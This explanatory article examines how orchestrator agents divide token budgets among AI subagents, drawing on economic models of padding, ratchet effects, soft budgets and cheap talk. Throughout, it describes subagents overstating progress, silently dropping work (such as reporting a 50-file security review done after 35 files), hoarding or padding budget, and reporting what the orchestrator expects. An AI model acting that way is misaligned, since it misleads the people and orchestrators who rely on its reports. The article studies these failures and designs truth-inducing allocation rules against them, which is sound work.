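# Budget allocation between orchestrators and subagents in AI agent systems

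## How an orchestrator passes a budget to its subagents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files or running programs, and reading the results. For large tasks, developers often arrange several agents in a hierarchy. The orchestrator splits the task, starts other agents, called subagents, to work on parts of it, and combines the results they report back. Every agent costs money to run, so the orchestrator or its developer also has to decide how much each subagent may use. This amount is the subagent's budget, which can be set in tokens (the units of text by which providers bill a model's use), money, tool calls, steps or time.

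According to *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and Anthropic's multi-agent research system used about fifteen times as many.

Dividing such a budget well is hard because the orchestrator usually knows less about each part of the task than the subagent working on it, and often sees only that subagent's report. A head office dividing money among its departments has much the same problem. The question is whether subagents overstate their progress, hoard tokens that others need or drop work without saying so, and which safeguards prevent this.

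### Models and ordinary code

A model reads and writes text as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, must hold everything it is working from, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. The model only produces text, so the harness, the software around it, runs the tool calls it requests, tracks usage and can stop the run.

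Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the loop in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt. If the response requests a tool, the harness runs the tool and sends back the result. This repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool, and the harness then returns that final text with the token count and cost. Each round trip is a turn. A developer can cap the number of turns or the dollars spent, but neither cap is on by default. Without one, the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools.

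The orchestrator is usually a model too, and decides turn by turn what to start next, but it can also leave that job to code. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes how Claude, the company's model, writes a script once, and ordinary software then runs it, starts the subagents and holds their results. UT Austin teaches a similar division of labour: "Models solve tasks; code owns readiness, budgets, and barriers." A barrier is a point where later work waits until earlier work has passed its checks.

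Even a plain figure such as 100,000 tokens needs a counting rule, because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a budget that counts each piece of text once, when the model first reads or writes it. In its example, a security audit has a budget of 100,000 tokens. On the first turn, the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a tool call. On the second, it reads 2,800 tokens of tool output and writes 4,000 more. On the third, it reads 1,200 and writes a report of 6,000. The audit has then used 19,000 tokens and has 81,000 left.

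### One delegated task

Suppose a user wants to release a program and gives an orchestrator 100,000 tokens, counted in this way, to spend on subagents. This budget excludes the tokens the orchestrator itself reads and writes. The orchestrator starts one subagent to correct the documentation, one to fix the failing tests and one to review 50 files for security holes. Competent work needs 10,000 tokens for the documentation, 30,000 for the tests and 80,000 for the security review, but nobody knows these figures in advance. The total is 120,000 tokens, so at least one task will go unfinished.

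How the orchestrator splits the job affects how much of the budget its subagents use. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a coding session with four subagents, two of which worked in the same area of the code. Those two had to learn the same architecture and conventions separately before they could start.

What the orchestrator tells a subagent also matters. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, a new subagent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the orchestrator passes down only a written prompt, and the subagent has to use its own budget to rediscover whatever the prompt leaves out. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system whose orchestrator delegates all the work, choosing an instruction, background material, tools and a model for each subagent. On 50 questions from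 GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, the system scored 96% when the orchestrator selected the relevant background, 86% when it passed on none and 84% when it passed on everything.

While the subagents run, the orchestrator can wait or do other work. A subagent may also start its own subagents, up to three layers deep by default in Anthropic's kit, and it then faces the same problem of dividing a budget.

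Finally, the subagent reports back to the orchestrator. In AORCHESTRA, a subagent on a terminal task gives its status as "done" or "partial" and lists the steps that worked and the steps that failed. The orchestrator uses this report to decide whether to accept the result or delegate again, and at the end it submits the result or composes an answer. Where tests exist, code can make part of that decision. In the UT Austin design, the coordinating software merges a subagent's work only if it comes with a record of passing tests, then reruns the tests on the combined program.

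### Four ways to grant a budget

A budget can be advice or a limit. Anthropic's task budget is advice. The model gets a running countdown and uses it to pace its work, but may go over. A cap is a limit that the harness enforces by refusing further usage. Anthropic suggests combining the two. There are four basic ways to set the amounts for either.

Under a fixed split, each subagent receives a set amount before it starts. An even split of the 100,000 tokens gives each about 33,300. The documentation subagent finishes with 23,300 to spare and the test subagent with 3,300, while the security subagent runs out less than halfway through its review. The part of a grant that exceeds what the work needs is called slack. Here it comes to nearly 27,000 tokens, which the security subagent could have used. Ruan and colleagues used fixed grants in their experiments, giving every subagent 50 steps, whatever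 its task, and the orchestrator ten attempts. Their orchestrator could raise or lower the cost of a subtask by choosing a different model, but it could not move steps from an easy subtask to a hard one.

A shared pool avoids that waste, because all three subagents draw on the same 100,000 tokens until they run out. If the subagents spend at the same pace, the documentation and the tests get done and the security subagent gets 60,000. But if the test subagent falls into a loop, it uses tokens that the security review needs, and no limit of its own stops it. The dollar cap in Anthropic's kit works as a pool. Subagents' spending counts toward one total, and once the total reaches the cap, the harness blocks new subagents and stops any still running in the background. A shortage therefore tends to cut short the longest task, however important it is.

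An orchestrator can instead ask each subagent how much it needs and grant budgets on that basis. Honest and accurate requests would help it set priorities. If it knew the three figures and cared most about security, it could give the documentation and the security review their full budgets, 90,000 in total, and postpone the tests. But accurate requests are hard to get even when subagents have no motive to mislead. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* relays Anthropic's finding that agents struggle to judge how much effort a task deserves, which is why developers write rules of thumb for it into the orchestrator's prompt.

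The way the orchestrator handles requests can also penalize honest ones. Suppose it scales all three down in proportion until they fit. The subagents get about 8,300, 25,000 and 66,700 tokens, and none of them finishes. A subagent can protect itself by padding, which means asking for more than the work should need. If the documentation subagent had asked for 13,300 and the test subagent for 40,000, the same scaling would have given them almost exactly what they needed and left less for the security review. A subagent can also lowball, which means asking for less than the work will need. If the security subagent asked for 60,000, the total would be 100,000 and the orchestrator would approve all three requests, but the shortfall would become apparent only after the tokens were used up.

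With a small grant and top-ups, the orchestrator decides whether to give a subagent more tokens each time it runs out. Suppose three subagents get 10,000 tokens each, and the documentation subagent finishes. The other two get 20,000 more each, and the test subagent finishes. The orchestrator now has 30,000 tokens left, but the security review still needs 50,000. If the security subagent reports this, the orchestrator can narrow the review to the riskiest files or ask the user for more tokens. If the subagent wrongly reports that it has nearly finished, the orchestrator will probably spend the last 30,000 and still have no complete review. Top-ups limit how many tokens a bad first estimate can waste, but the orchestrator has to rely on a progress report each time it decides to continue.

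Top-ups also require that a subagent can resume where it stopped. In current versions of Anthropic's kit, the harness labels the output of a subagent that reaches its turn limit as partial, and the orchestrator can resume that subagent with its full history. In AORCHESTRA, each new subagent on a terminal task starts on a fresh copy of the machine without the earlier work, so the orchestrator has to describe which steps to repeat.

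### What the orchestrator can see

The subagent's report is the only thing that always reaches the orchestrator, unless the subagent fails outright. In Anthropic's kit, the subagent's tool calls and their results stay in its context, and only its final message goes to the orchestrator. The orchestrator may then summarise that message for the user.

A fuller record usually exists. Anthropic stores each subagent's transcript, which contains everything it wrote, did and received, in a separate file, but reading a transcript takes many tokens. When Garg let the orchestrator check on its running subagents, the tool twice fetched a complete transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and all of it stayed in the orchestrator's context for the rest of the session. The orchestrator later reported that these checks had used more tokens than the work its four subagents had duplicated, though Garg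 had no token figures for individual calls and treats that ranking as a hypothesis. In the release example, reading transcripts in full could take about as many tokens as the work itself. Ruan and colleagues instead had another model condense each transcript into a few points on what the subagent had completed and what remained. That helps against a misleading report, but it uses more tokens, and the summary may contain mistakes of its own.

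Reading the spending meter uses almost no tokens. *Parse Task tool result metrics (tokens, tool uses, duration)* (hikari, 2026) reproduces a reading from one Claude Code subagent: 34,324 tokens, 33 tool uses and just under 200 seconds. Some systems give the orchestrator little more than this. With pi.dev's *Pi subagent*, an add-on for another coding agent, the orchestrator receives only the final text and the usage statistics, not the reasoning or the record of tool calls. A meter shows how much a subagent spent but not what it accomplished. A subagent that read 33 relevant files and one that ran the same failing command 33 times could produce the same reading.

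The orchestrator most needs to know how many more tokens the work will take, but no record contains that figure. A transcript covers only what a subagent has already done, so the remaining need must be estimated. The subagent can estimate it better than the orchestrator can, but may still get it wrong. Even if the security review used 80,000 tokens in total, that would not prove it needed 80,000.

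### Overstated progress, silent abandonment and hoarding

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) calls it "agentic laziness" when Claude stops partway through a long task and declares it done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. The example does not show how often this happens. "Laziness" also suggests a motive, which an observer cannot see, so it is more useful to define such behaviours by what the records show.

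A subagent overstates its progress when it reports more work or success than the record of its actions shows. This can be tested by checking each claim in the report against that record. If the security subagent reports that it reviewed 50 files but the transcript shows that it opened 35, it has overstated its progress. The check doesn't cover the quality of the program, so a subagent that ran the tests and accurately reported that they passed has not overstated its progress, even if the tests later turn out to be poor.

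Silent abandonment means stopping before the work is done without saying so. To detect it, the observer uses the record to list the parts of the assignment that were incomplete when the subagent stopped, then checks whether the subagent's report mentions them. If a subagent assigned 50 files describes 35 accurately and leaves out the other 15, it has silently abandoned the work. If it claims to have finished all 50, it has also overstated its progress. A subagent that stops early and names the 15 files it did not reach has done neither.

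Hoarding is holding or using up budget that would do more good elsewhere. Detecting it requires usage readings from at least two subagents. One must have kept tokens, or spent them on steps that didn't change its result, while another reached its limit with work remaining. The first subagent must also have had a way to return the tokens. Under the even split, the orchestrator gives the documentation subagent 23,300 more tokens than it needs. If the system has no way to return them, the split is at fault. An evaluator can check whether the tokens would have done more good elsewhere by rerunning the job with them moved to the security review and comparing the results.

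### Incentive and error

Here, a subagent has an incentive to misreport if something in its instructions or history makes misleading reports more likely than they would be without it. This definition doesn't depend on what the subagent wants or feels, so it applies even though a subagent isn't paid and usually ends with its task.

In AORCHESTRA's terminal and coding tasks, the subagent sees a countdown of its steps and a warning that if it runs out before reporting, its work "is lost and marked as timeout". The prompt for GAIA questions includes an instruction to finish at once when five steps or fewer remain. Both encourage early reports, but neither requires false ones, and the terminal prompt allows the subagent to report unfinished work as "partial". It would take an experiment to establish whether the countdown leads subagents to claim "done" more often than their work supports.

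Training can leave a model with a similar tendency. It adjusts the model toward outputs that scored well, so if the scoring doesn't distinguish real success from apparent success, the model may learn to produce outputs that only look successful. A subagent could then carry this habit into a task where it gains nothing by it. Experiments on trained models can test whether they learn the habit.

Developers also choose which agents and prompts to keep. Ruan and colleagues had a model rewrite their orchestrator's instructions over five rounds, with six recorded runs in each, and kept the version with the best balance of performance and cost. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 72.12% to 75.15%, and the average cost of a task fell from $0.70 to $0.57. GAIA has known answers, so subagents cannot raise the score by overstating their success. A developer without known answers who kept whichever prompt produced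 the most reports of success could unintentionally favour subagents that overstate.

Ordinary errors can look the same as silent abandonment. In Anthropic's sample workflow script, a separate subagent audits each file in a list. If a subagent fails permanently or the user stops it, the software puts an empty value in place of its result, and the script's last line removes all empty values. Run on 50 files with 15 failures, the script would return 35 audits and no mention of the other 15 files. Anthropic also warns that if a developer's software subtracts re-sent text from the budget, the countdown falls too fast and the model wraps up with tokens left. A long task may outgrow the context window, in which case the harness replaces older text with a summary. If that summary omits 15 file names, the model has no reminder that those files exist.

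The case is more ambiguous when a budget is plainly too small. Anthropic reports that the model may then refuse the task, cut it down sharply or stop early with a partial result. This may be a sensible response to the budget, and it becomes silent abandonment only if the report conceals what the model left out.

An experiment could separate the effects of incentives and errors by keeping the task and budget fixed and varying only the consequence of reporting "partial". The orchestrator could tell half the security subagents that a "partial" report will get them more budget, and the other half that it will lose them their work. Lost file names and faulty countdowns should affect both groups equally, so if the second group reported "done" more often at the same stage of the work, that would suggest the instructions were responsible. If the groups did not differ, that would rule out only the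 instructions, because a habit from training could affect both groups.

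## Theory of why a better-informed subordinate misstates its needs

Economists modelled this problem for factories, ministries and company departments long before AI agents existed. In their models, a superior sets the rules for allocating resources or rewards, and subordinates, who each hold private information, choose what to report and what to do. The economist works out each subordinate's best choice and judges the rules by the result. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) surveys the history of this set-up.

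These models assume that the subordinate has certain goals. An AI subagent may lack those goals but still fit the models if it has certain tendencies. It counts as valuing slack if it tends to request or use more budget than its work needs. It persists if later decisions can still affect it, for example because the orchestrator resumes it with its history or developers train the next version on its results. It counts as expecting later rounds if something in its prompt, history or training makes its present behaviour depend on future grants.

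### Padding and capital rationing

Antle and Eppen (1985) showed in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* that private information can explain why firms give some departments more money than they need while refusing to fund other profitable projects. In their model, as Baiman, Heinle and Saouma summarise it in *Multi-stage Capital Budgeting with Delayed Consumption of Slack*, everyone knows what a project costs but only the manager knows its rate of return. The manager can keep any money the project doesn't need, and so has a reason to understate the return.

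A version with a hidden cost is closer to the case of tokens. *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 2000) writes the manager's utility as s + t − cx − a, where s is a fixed salary, t is the money the manager receives for the project, cx is the true cost of producing x units, and a is the effort of finding a good project. The difference t − cx is slack, which the manager values as much as salary.

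Suppose the result of a task is worth 40,000 tokens to an orchestrator, and the task is equally likely to need any amount between 10,000 and 50,000. Only the subordinate knows the need, and it values leftover budget. If the orchestrator also knew the need, it would fund the 75% of tasks that need less than 40,000 and grant each exactly what it needs. Those tasks need 25,000 on average, so the net gain would average 15,000 per funded task, or 11,250 across all tasks, including the ones it refused.

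Now suppose the orchestrator has only the subordinate's request to go on. If it grants any request up to 40,000, every subordinate that can do its task for that amount asks for 40,000, and the orchestrator gains nothing. Granting smaller amounts for smaller requests doesn't help, because a subordinate will always make the request that brings the larger grant. The orchestrator can do no better than offer one flat grant, b, to any subordinate that can finish the task with it. Its expected net gain is

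(b − 10,000) / 40,000 × (40,000 − b)

The fraction is the share of tasks that need no more than b, and the last term is the gain on each funded task. Their product is largest at b = 25,000, where the orchestrator funds 37.5% of tasks and gains 15,000 on each. Averaged over all tasks, the gain is 5,625, half the efficient figure.

Slack and refusals account for equal parts of the loss. The funded tasks need 17,500 tokens on average, so they leave an average of 7,500 tokens of slack. An equal number of tasks need between 25,000 and 40,000, and by refusing them the orchestrator gives up an average gain of 7,500 on each. It cannot reduce one loss without increasing the other. A grant of 26,000 would fund another 2.5% of tasks with a gain of 14,000 each, which adds 350 to the average gain across all tasks. But it would also give an extra 1,000 tokens to each task the orchestrator already funds,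 which subtracts 375.

The orchestrator must also stick to its offer. Funding a subordinate that truthfully reports needing 30,000 tokens would bring a gain of 10,000, but if the orchestrator makes that exception, every subordinate has a reason to report 30,000. In Antle and Eppen's terms, the best policy sets the hurdle rate, the minimum return on a project, above the cost of capital. Here the orchestrator requires a 60% return, or 40,000 tokens of value for a budget of 25,000, although any return above zero would leave it better off.

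Slack can also be useful. Arya and colleagues show that a manager who expects to keep part of any saving has a reason to search harder for a cheap project. That reason disappears if head office can observe the cost in advance and cut the budget to match, so head office sometimes does better with later and less detailed information.

The example depends on the subordinate using up whatever is left over. An AI subagent often cannot do that, because it stops when its task is finished and the provider doesn't bill for unused tokens. If subagents reliably stopped at that point and declined tasks they couldn't finish, the orchestrator could set a limit of 40,000 on every task, pay only for actual use and collect the full 11,250. Padding does harm if a subagent tends to fill spare budget with low-value work, or if other subagents cannot use the tokens reserved for it. The subagent doesn't have to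 persist or expect later rounds, because the model has only one round.

A subagent could also have a reason to pad its request without valuing slack for its own sake. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, studied an adviser who shares the superior's preferences about a set of projects but ignores what the superior could gain by choosing none of them. Even this adviser sometimes recommends a project that looks better over one that both of them would prefer. A subagent whose instructions cover only its own task is in a similar position. Extra tokens might improve its result a little while leaving fewer for tasks it cannot see.

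### Hoarding to protect the next budget

A subordinate may also use up budget to avoid revealing how little it needs. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described the practice of basing future targets partly on current performance. This creates what economists call the ratchet effect, in which an enterprise has a reason to hold back because doing well earns a reward now but brings a harder target later.

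*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner and a firm over two periods. Only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, and its productivity does not change between periods. The planner observes the firm's output in the first period and then sets new terms for the second. A productive firm earns more under the new terms if the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it may produce less in the first period to hide its productivity. The planner can get the firm to reveal its productivity by paying more for first-period output than would be best if there were no second period. The problem arises because the planner cannot promise to ignore what it learns. Laffont and Tirole (1988) argue that this is common inside organisations, since contracts are costly to write and nobody can foresee every contingency.

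With budgets, the subordinate hides its efficiency by spending what it doesn't need. Suppose an orchestrator grants 40,000 tokens for a task, then sets the grant for the next similar task at whatever the first one used. An efficient subordinate needs only 20,000. If it returns the rest, its next grant will be 20,000, but if it spends the rest on needless checks, its next grant will be 40,000, half of it slack. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) describes the same incentive in government, where unspent money can signal that an agency needs less.

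Of these models, this one requires the most assumptions when applied to an AI subagent. The subagent must value slack, persist and expect another round, and the orchestrator must base later grants on past usage. A subagent that ends with its task has no next budget to protect, but one that the orchestrator resumes might, as might a new one told in its prompt that unused tokens will reduce future grants. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found that competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect among human subjects.

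### Hoarding before a deadline

Budgets that expire can lead to hoarding even if nobody looks at past spending. Liebman and Mahoney model a government agency that has one budget to spend over the two halves of a year. Spending x in a half is worth αv(x), where v rises more and more slowly as spending grows and α is a random measure of how much the agency needs the money in that half. The agency learns each α only when that half begins, and it loses any money left at the end of the year. Its best plan is to hold some money back in the first half in case the need is high in the second, then spend everything that remains.

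Suppose a subordinate has 60,000 tokens for a job in two halves. The value of each half is α times the logarithm of the tokens spent on it, where α is 1 or 3 with equal probability and the subordinate learns it when that half begins. If α is 1 in the first half, the best plan is to spend 20,000 tokens there and keep 40,000. If α is 3, it is to spend 36,000 and keep 24,000. On average, the subordinate spends 28,000 tokens in the first half and 32,000 in the second. If α then turns out to be 1 in the second half, the last token spent there adds only half as much value as the last token spent in the first half, but the subordinate still spends it because it has no other use for it.

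The agency in this model values its projects exactly as Congress does, but it ignores what the money could do elsewhere. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when the last dollar brings less value than it costs society. An AI subagent could behave the same way even if it had no preference for slack and did not persist after its task. It would need to plan ahead within the task, see its remaining budget, and tend to keep improving its result until the budget runs out. The model would not fit a subagent that stops once its work is good enough.

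A late rush of spending can also have causes other than holding money back as a precaution. *Putting It Off for Later* (Baumann, 2019) offers evidence from British government spending against the precautionary explanation and proposes procrastination instead. Similarly, a late burst of token use would not show that a subagent had been saving for an emergency.

### Lowballing and the soft budget constraint

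The subordinate in the models so far gains by appearing to need a lot, but it may gain by appearing to need little if the superior will cover an overrun. The economist János Kornai saw this in socialist economies, where firms knew that the state would cover their losses, and named it the soft budget constraint. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines it as a case where an enterprise, once started, can obtain more money than the funder would have thought efficient beforehand.

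*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why a funder that cares only about profit would keep funding a poor project. Entrepreneurs ask a bank for loans. Good projects take one period and poor projects take two, and each period costs one unit of capital. The bank cannot tell the projects apart until it has made the first loan, and an unfinished project returns nothing. If a poor project returns more than one unit but less than two, no bank would knowingly start it, but a bank that had already started it would do better to finish it. An entrepreneur with a poor project gains personally if it is finished and loses if it stops halfway, so an entrepreneur who expects the second loan asks for the first.

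Suppose a task will use 50,000 tokens and its result is worth 40,000. An orchestrator that knew this would refuse the task, since it would lose 10,000. But the subordinate requests only 20,000, and the orchestrator agrees. When those tokens are gone, the subordinate reports that it needs 30,000 more. Stopping would leave the orchestrator with no result and a loss of 20,000. It continues instead, because spending another 30,000 for a result worth 40,000 reduces its total loss to 10,000.

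An orchestrator that expects some requests to be understated may still end up in this position. Suppose half of all requests for 20,000 tokens are accurate and the other half come from tasks that will need 50,000. Each accurate request gains 20,000 and each understated one loses 10,000, so funding them all gains 5,000 on average, which is better than refusing them all. If the orchestrator could commit to never topping up a grant, subordinates that gain only from finished work would stop proposing the 50,000-token tasks, and the average gain over the same set of tasks would be 10,000.

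A threat to stop funding works only if the subordinate believes it. Dewatripont and Maskin show that dividing capital among several banks can make the threat credible, because the first bank must share the return with another lender and so has less reason to monitor the project closely. This makes the project less valuable, so refinancing it may no longer be profitable. Dividing the capital can also deter slow projects that are worth funding. A token cap has a similar drawback, since it also stops a task that needs 50,000 tokens and is worth 80,000.

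An orchestrator that adds budget to a losing task may be following a sound policy rather than lacking resolve. Baiman and colleagues studied a two-stage project in which the manager enjoys the slack only if the project continues. The firm does best by committing in advance to continue some projects at a loss and to drop some profitable ones, depending on how much the manager requested at the start. Tying the second-stage decision to the first request gives the manager a reason to make that request truthfully.

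A soft budget can also weaken the incentive to save. Maskin describes a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopoly could turn its loss into a profit by making an investment. It may decline, even if the investment costs nothing, because the government will pay a larger subsidy to keep it running. Similarly, a subordinate that can count on top-ups has little reason to look for a method that uses less of its budget.

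An orchestrator already behaves as the model assumes if it decides on each top-up by comparing the tokens still needed with the value of the result. For the model to apply, the subagent must also tend to favour starting and finishing a task over declining it, and its low request must depend on the prospect of a top-up. It needn't value slack or persist after its task ends. If the subagent underestimates the work by mistake, the orchestrator still faces the same choice after 20,000 tokens. An orchestrator that picks the smallest requests would tend to select such underestimates, even if no subagent had an incentive to understate its needs.

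### Hidden effort and rewards for the report

A subordinate can also misstate what it has done with its budget. In the standard model of hidden effort, the employer sees only an imperfect sign of the worker's effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extends this model to jobs with several parts. The worker chooses how much effort t to put into each part, at a personal cost C(t), and the employer receives a benefit B(t). The employer may be unable to observe that benefit and instead pays according to signals x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) depends on effort and ε is random error. If pay is αx + β, the worker chooses t to maximize αμ(t) − C(t). B(t) doesn't appear in that expression, so the worker has no reason to do work that doesn't affect the signals.

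This can explain silent abandonment. In the earlier example, a security review stopped after 35 of its 50 files. Suppose the subordinate had 24,000 tokens left, enough to review the other 15 at 1,600 tokens each. If the orchestrator rewards any report that looks complete, and a summary of 35 files looks as complete as a summary of 50, then reviewing the rest doesn't increase the reward, and a subordinate with even a slight preference for less work will stop at 35.

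The same model can explain overstated progress, because Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for activities that change the signal without producing any benefit, such as manipulating accounts. If the reward depends on the number of files listed in the report, the subordinate can earn the same reward by reading the other 15 files, which takes 24,000 tokens, or by adding 15 false lines, which takes a few hundred.

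A stronger incentive can make this worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. When different parts of a job compete for the worker's attention and some are hard to measure, a fixed wage can be best. In the security review, a larger reward for each file listed could produce a longer list and less careful reading.

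For an AI subagent, something else must stand in for the wage and the cost of effort. The wage could be a high training score for reports that evaluators accepted. The cost of effort could come from training that penalised long runs, or from a countdown like the one in AORCHESTRA. If neither is present, the theory gives no reason to expect misreporting. If training has instilled a habit of misreporting, the subagent can misreport without valuing slack, persisting after the task or expecting later rounds.

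An orchestrator that knows about such incentives can discount what it reads. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the consequences for messages that take no resources to send and that the receiver cannot check. *Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024) summarises their result: messages become less precise as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, until they carry no information.

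Suppose a subordinate's progress is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The orchestrator wants an accurate estimate, the subordinate wants one that is ten percentage points too high, and each one's loss grows with the square of the estimate's distance from what it wants. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the subordinate can then credibly send at most two different messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%", which the orchestrator interprets as 15% and 65%, the midpoints of the two ranges. These estimates are correct on average, but the orchestrator can't tell a task that is 40% complete from one that is 90% complete. The boundary is 30% because a subordinate at that point wants an estimate of 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Any finer scale would tempt the subordinate to exaggerate. If it wanted the estimate to be 25 points too high,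 no message would be credible.

This result assumes that the sender faces no penalty for a false message. A subagent trained to be honest could send more precise reports than the model predicts, even when its instructions favour a high estimate.

### Reports that match what the superior expects

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that when a superior judges work subjectively, the need to motivate subordinates to work can give them an incentive to agree with the superior. Robin Hanson's blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model simply. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss can check the employee's work only by comparing the two estimates, and so pays more when they are close.

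Suppose the quantity is the number of tokens that a security review needs. The orchestrator guesses 30,000, while the subordinate's evidence points to 80,000. If the subordinate knows nothing about the guess, its own best estimate is also its best prediction of what the orchestrator thinks, so the reward encourages careful work. Once it learns the guess, it does best to report 30,000 whatever it has found, so it requests too few tokens just to agree with the orchestrator. For the same reason, a subordinate that knows the orchestrator expects the review to be nearly finished will overstate its progress.

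Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Hanson objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide any opinion until the employee has reported, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. Hanson suggests that these bosses have superiors who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

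An orchestrator could have trouble hiding its expectations simply because it has to write the subagent's prompt, and an instruction such as "finish the last few files" contains an estimate of the work left. Prendergast's model applies only if the subagent can infer what the orchestrator expects and tends to match it. Training could produce that tendency if evaluators who couldn't check an answer gave higher scores to answers they already agreed with. The model doesn't require the subagent to value slack, persist or expect later rounds.

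## Theory of rules that reward truthful requests and reports

In the models above, subordinates misreport because an honest report would leave them worse off under the superior's rule. A superior who chooses the rule in advance may be able to remove that disadvantage. A truth-inducing rule makes an honest report the reporter's best choice. Some truth-inducing rules do this only through the way they divide the budget. Others attach charges, bonuses or penalties to reports, so they also require that the subordinate be trying to earn something.

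### Dividing a budget without payments

In the release example, the documentation, test and security subagents need 10,000, 30,000 and 80,000 tokens from a budget of 100,000. If the orchestrator scales honest requests down in proportion, the test subagent gets 25,000. If the test subagent asks for 39,000 instead, the requests total 129,000 and it gets 39/129 of the budget, or about 30,200. The extra tokens come from the other two, whose grants fall to about 7,800 and 62,000.

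Under the uniform rule, the orchestrator sets one ceiling, λ, for all subagents. A subagent that asks for less than λ gets what it asked for, and the rest get λ. If subagent i asks for rᵢ, it receives min(rᵢ, λ). The orchestrator chooses λ so that the grants add up to 100,000.

To find the ceiling, the orchestrator can start from an even split of about 33,300 each. The documentation subagent asks for only 10,000, which leaves 90,000 for the other two, or 45,000 each. The test subagent asks for 30,000, which leaves 60,000 for the security review. The ceiling is therefore 60,000, and the grants are 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000.

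No subagent can do better by misreporting its need, provided each benefits from budget up to its true need and no further. The security subagent is already at the ceiling, so it would still get 60,000 if it asked for 100,000, and it would get less if it asked for less than 60,000. The test subagent could get 39,000 by asking for it, but it has no use for the extra 9,000.

Sprumont (1991) proved in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* that only the uniform rule is efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof. Efficient here means that nobody gets more than it wants while the budget is short. Anonymous means that the grants don't depend on who makes which request. Strategy-proof means that honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, so a subagent doesn't need to guess the other requests. Under proportional scaling, the test subagent had to know them to work out that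 39,000 would be enough.

The proof assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that each agent has a favourite amount and likes a grant less the further it is from that amount. A subagent that always prefers more tokens violates this assumption. If the documentation subagent asks for 100,000 while the others stay honest, the ceiling falls to 35,000. The documentation subagent and the security review then get 35,000 each, although the documentation subagent needs only 10,000. If all three always want more, they all ask for the maximum and the orchestrator splits the budget evenly, giving each 33,300. The requests then reveal nothing about need, as in the capital-rationing model.

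The uniform rule also ignores which task matters most. It gives the documentation and test subagents enough tokens to finish but leaves the security review 20,000 short. Sprumont mentions another strategy-proof rule, a queue, in which each agent takes what it wants from whatever is left. If the security subagent goes first and the test subagent second, they get 80,000 and 20,000 tokens, and the documentation subagent gets nothing. The orchestrator can also set a higher ceiling for important tasks. If the ceiling for security is eight times as high as for the others, the grants are 10,000 for the documentation, 10,000 for the tests and 80,000 for security. Honesty is still the best choice, because the orchestrator sets the ratios between the ceilings without looking at the requests.

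### Active systems theory

Soviet researchers reached the same rule through a separate line of work. In 1969, V. N. Burkov of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow began developing active systems theory, a mathematical theory of organisations whose members have their own goals. According to Novikov, Burkov's school and Western economists did not cite each other in the early years. The school published a truth-inducing version of its allocation rules in 1989, two years before Sprumont's proof. The French economist Jean-Pascal Benassy had already introduced the uniform rule as a way of rationing goods.

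Burkov's central idea was the fair play principle. For each subordinate, the superior draws up a menu of possible grants based on the other subordinates' reports, then gives the subordinate the grant that is best for it according to its own report. Under the uniform rule, the test subagent's menu runs up to 45,000 tokens and the security subagent's up to 60,000. Burkov and Enaleev proved in 1985 that honesty is always the best choice if and only if such menus exist. Proportional scaling does not meet this condition. By changing its request, the test subagent could get any grant up to about 52,600 tokens, including the 30,000 it needs, but an honest request gets it only 25,000.

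The school also worked out the outcome of padding when every subordinate understands the rule and knows the others' needs. Suppose the orchestrator scales all requests down by the same proportion and accepts none above 100,000. The three subagents ask for about 16,700, 50,000 and 100,000, and get 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000. These grants are the same as under the uniform rule, and no subagent can do better by changing its request alone. Novikov reports that this holds for a family of rules that treat subordinates alike, including some that give priority to smaller requests.

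Padding by well-informed subagents therefore need not distort the final split. But it hides the size of the shortfall, because the padded requests total about 166,700 tokens and the orchestrator can't tell that it is only 20,000 short. Subagents that misjudge one another's requests may not reach this split at all. The uniform rule produces that split directly from honest requests.

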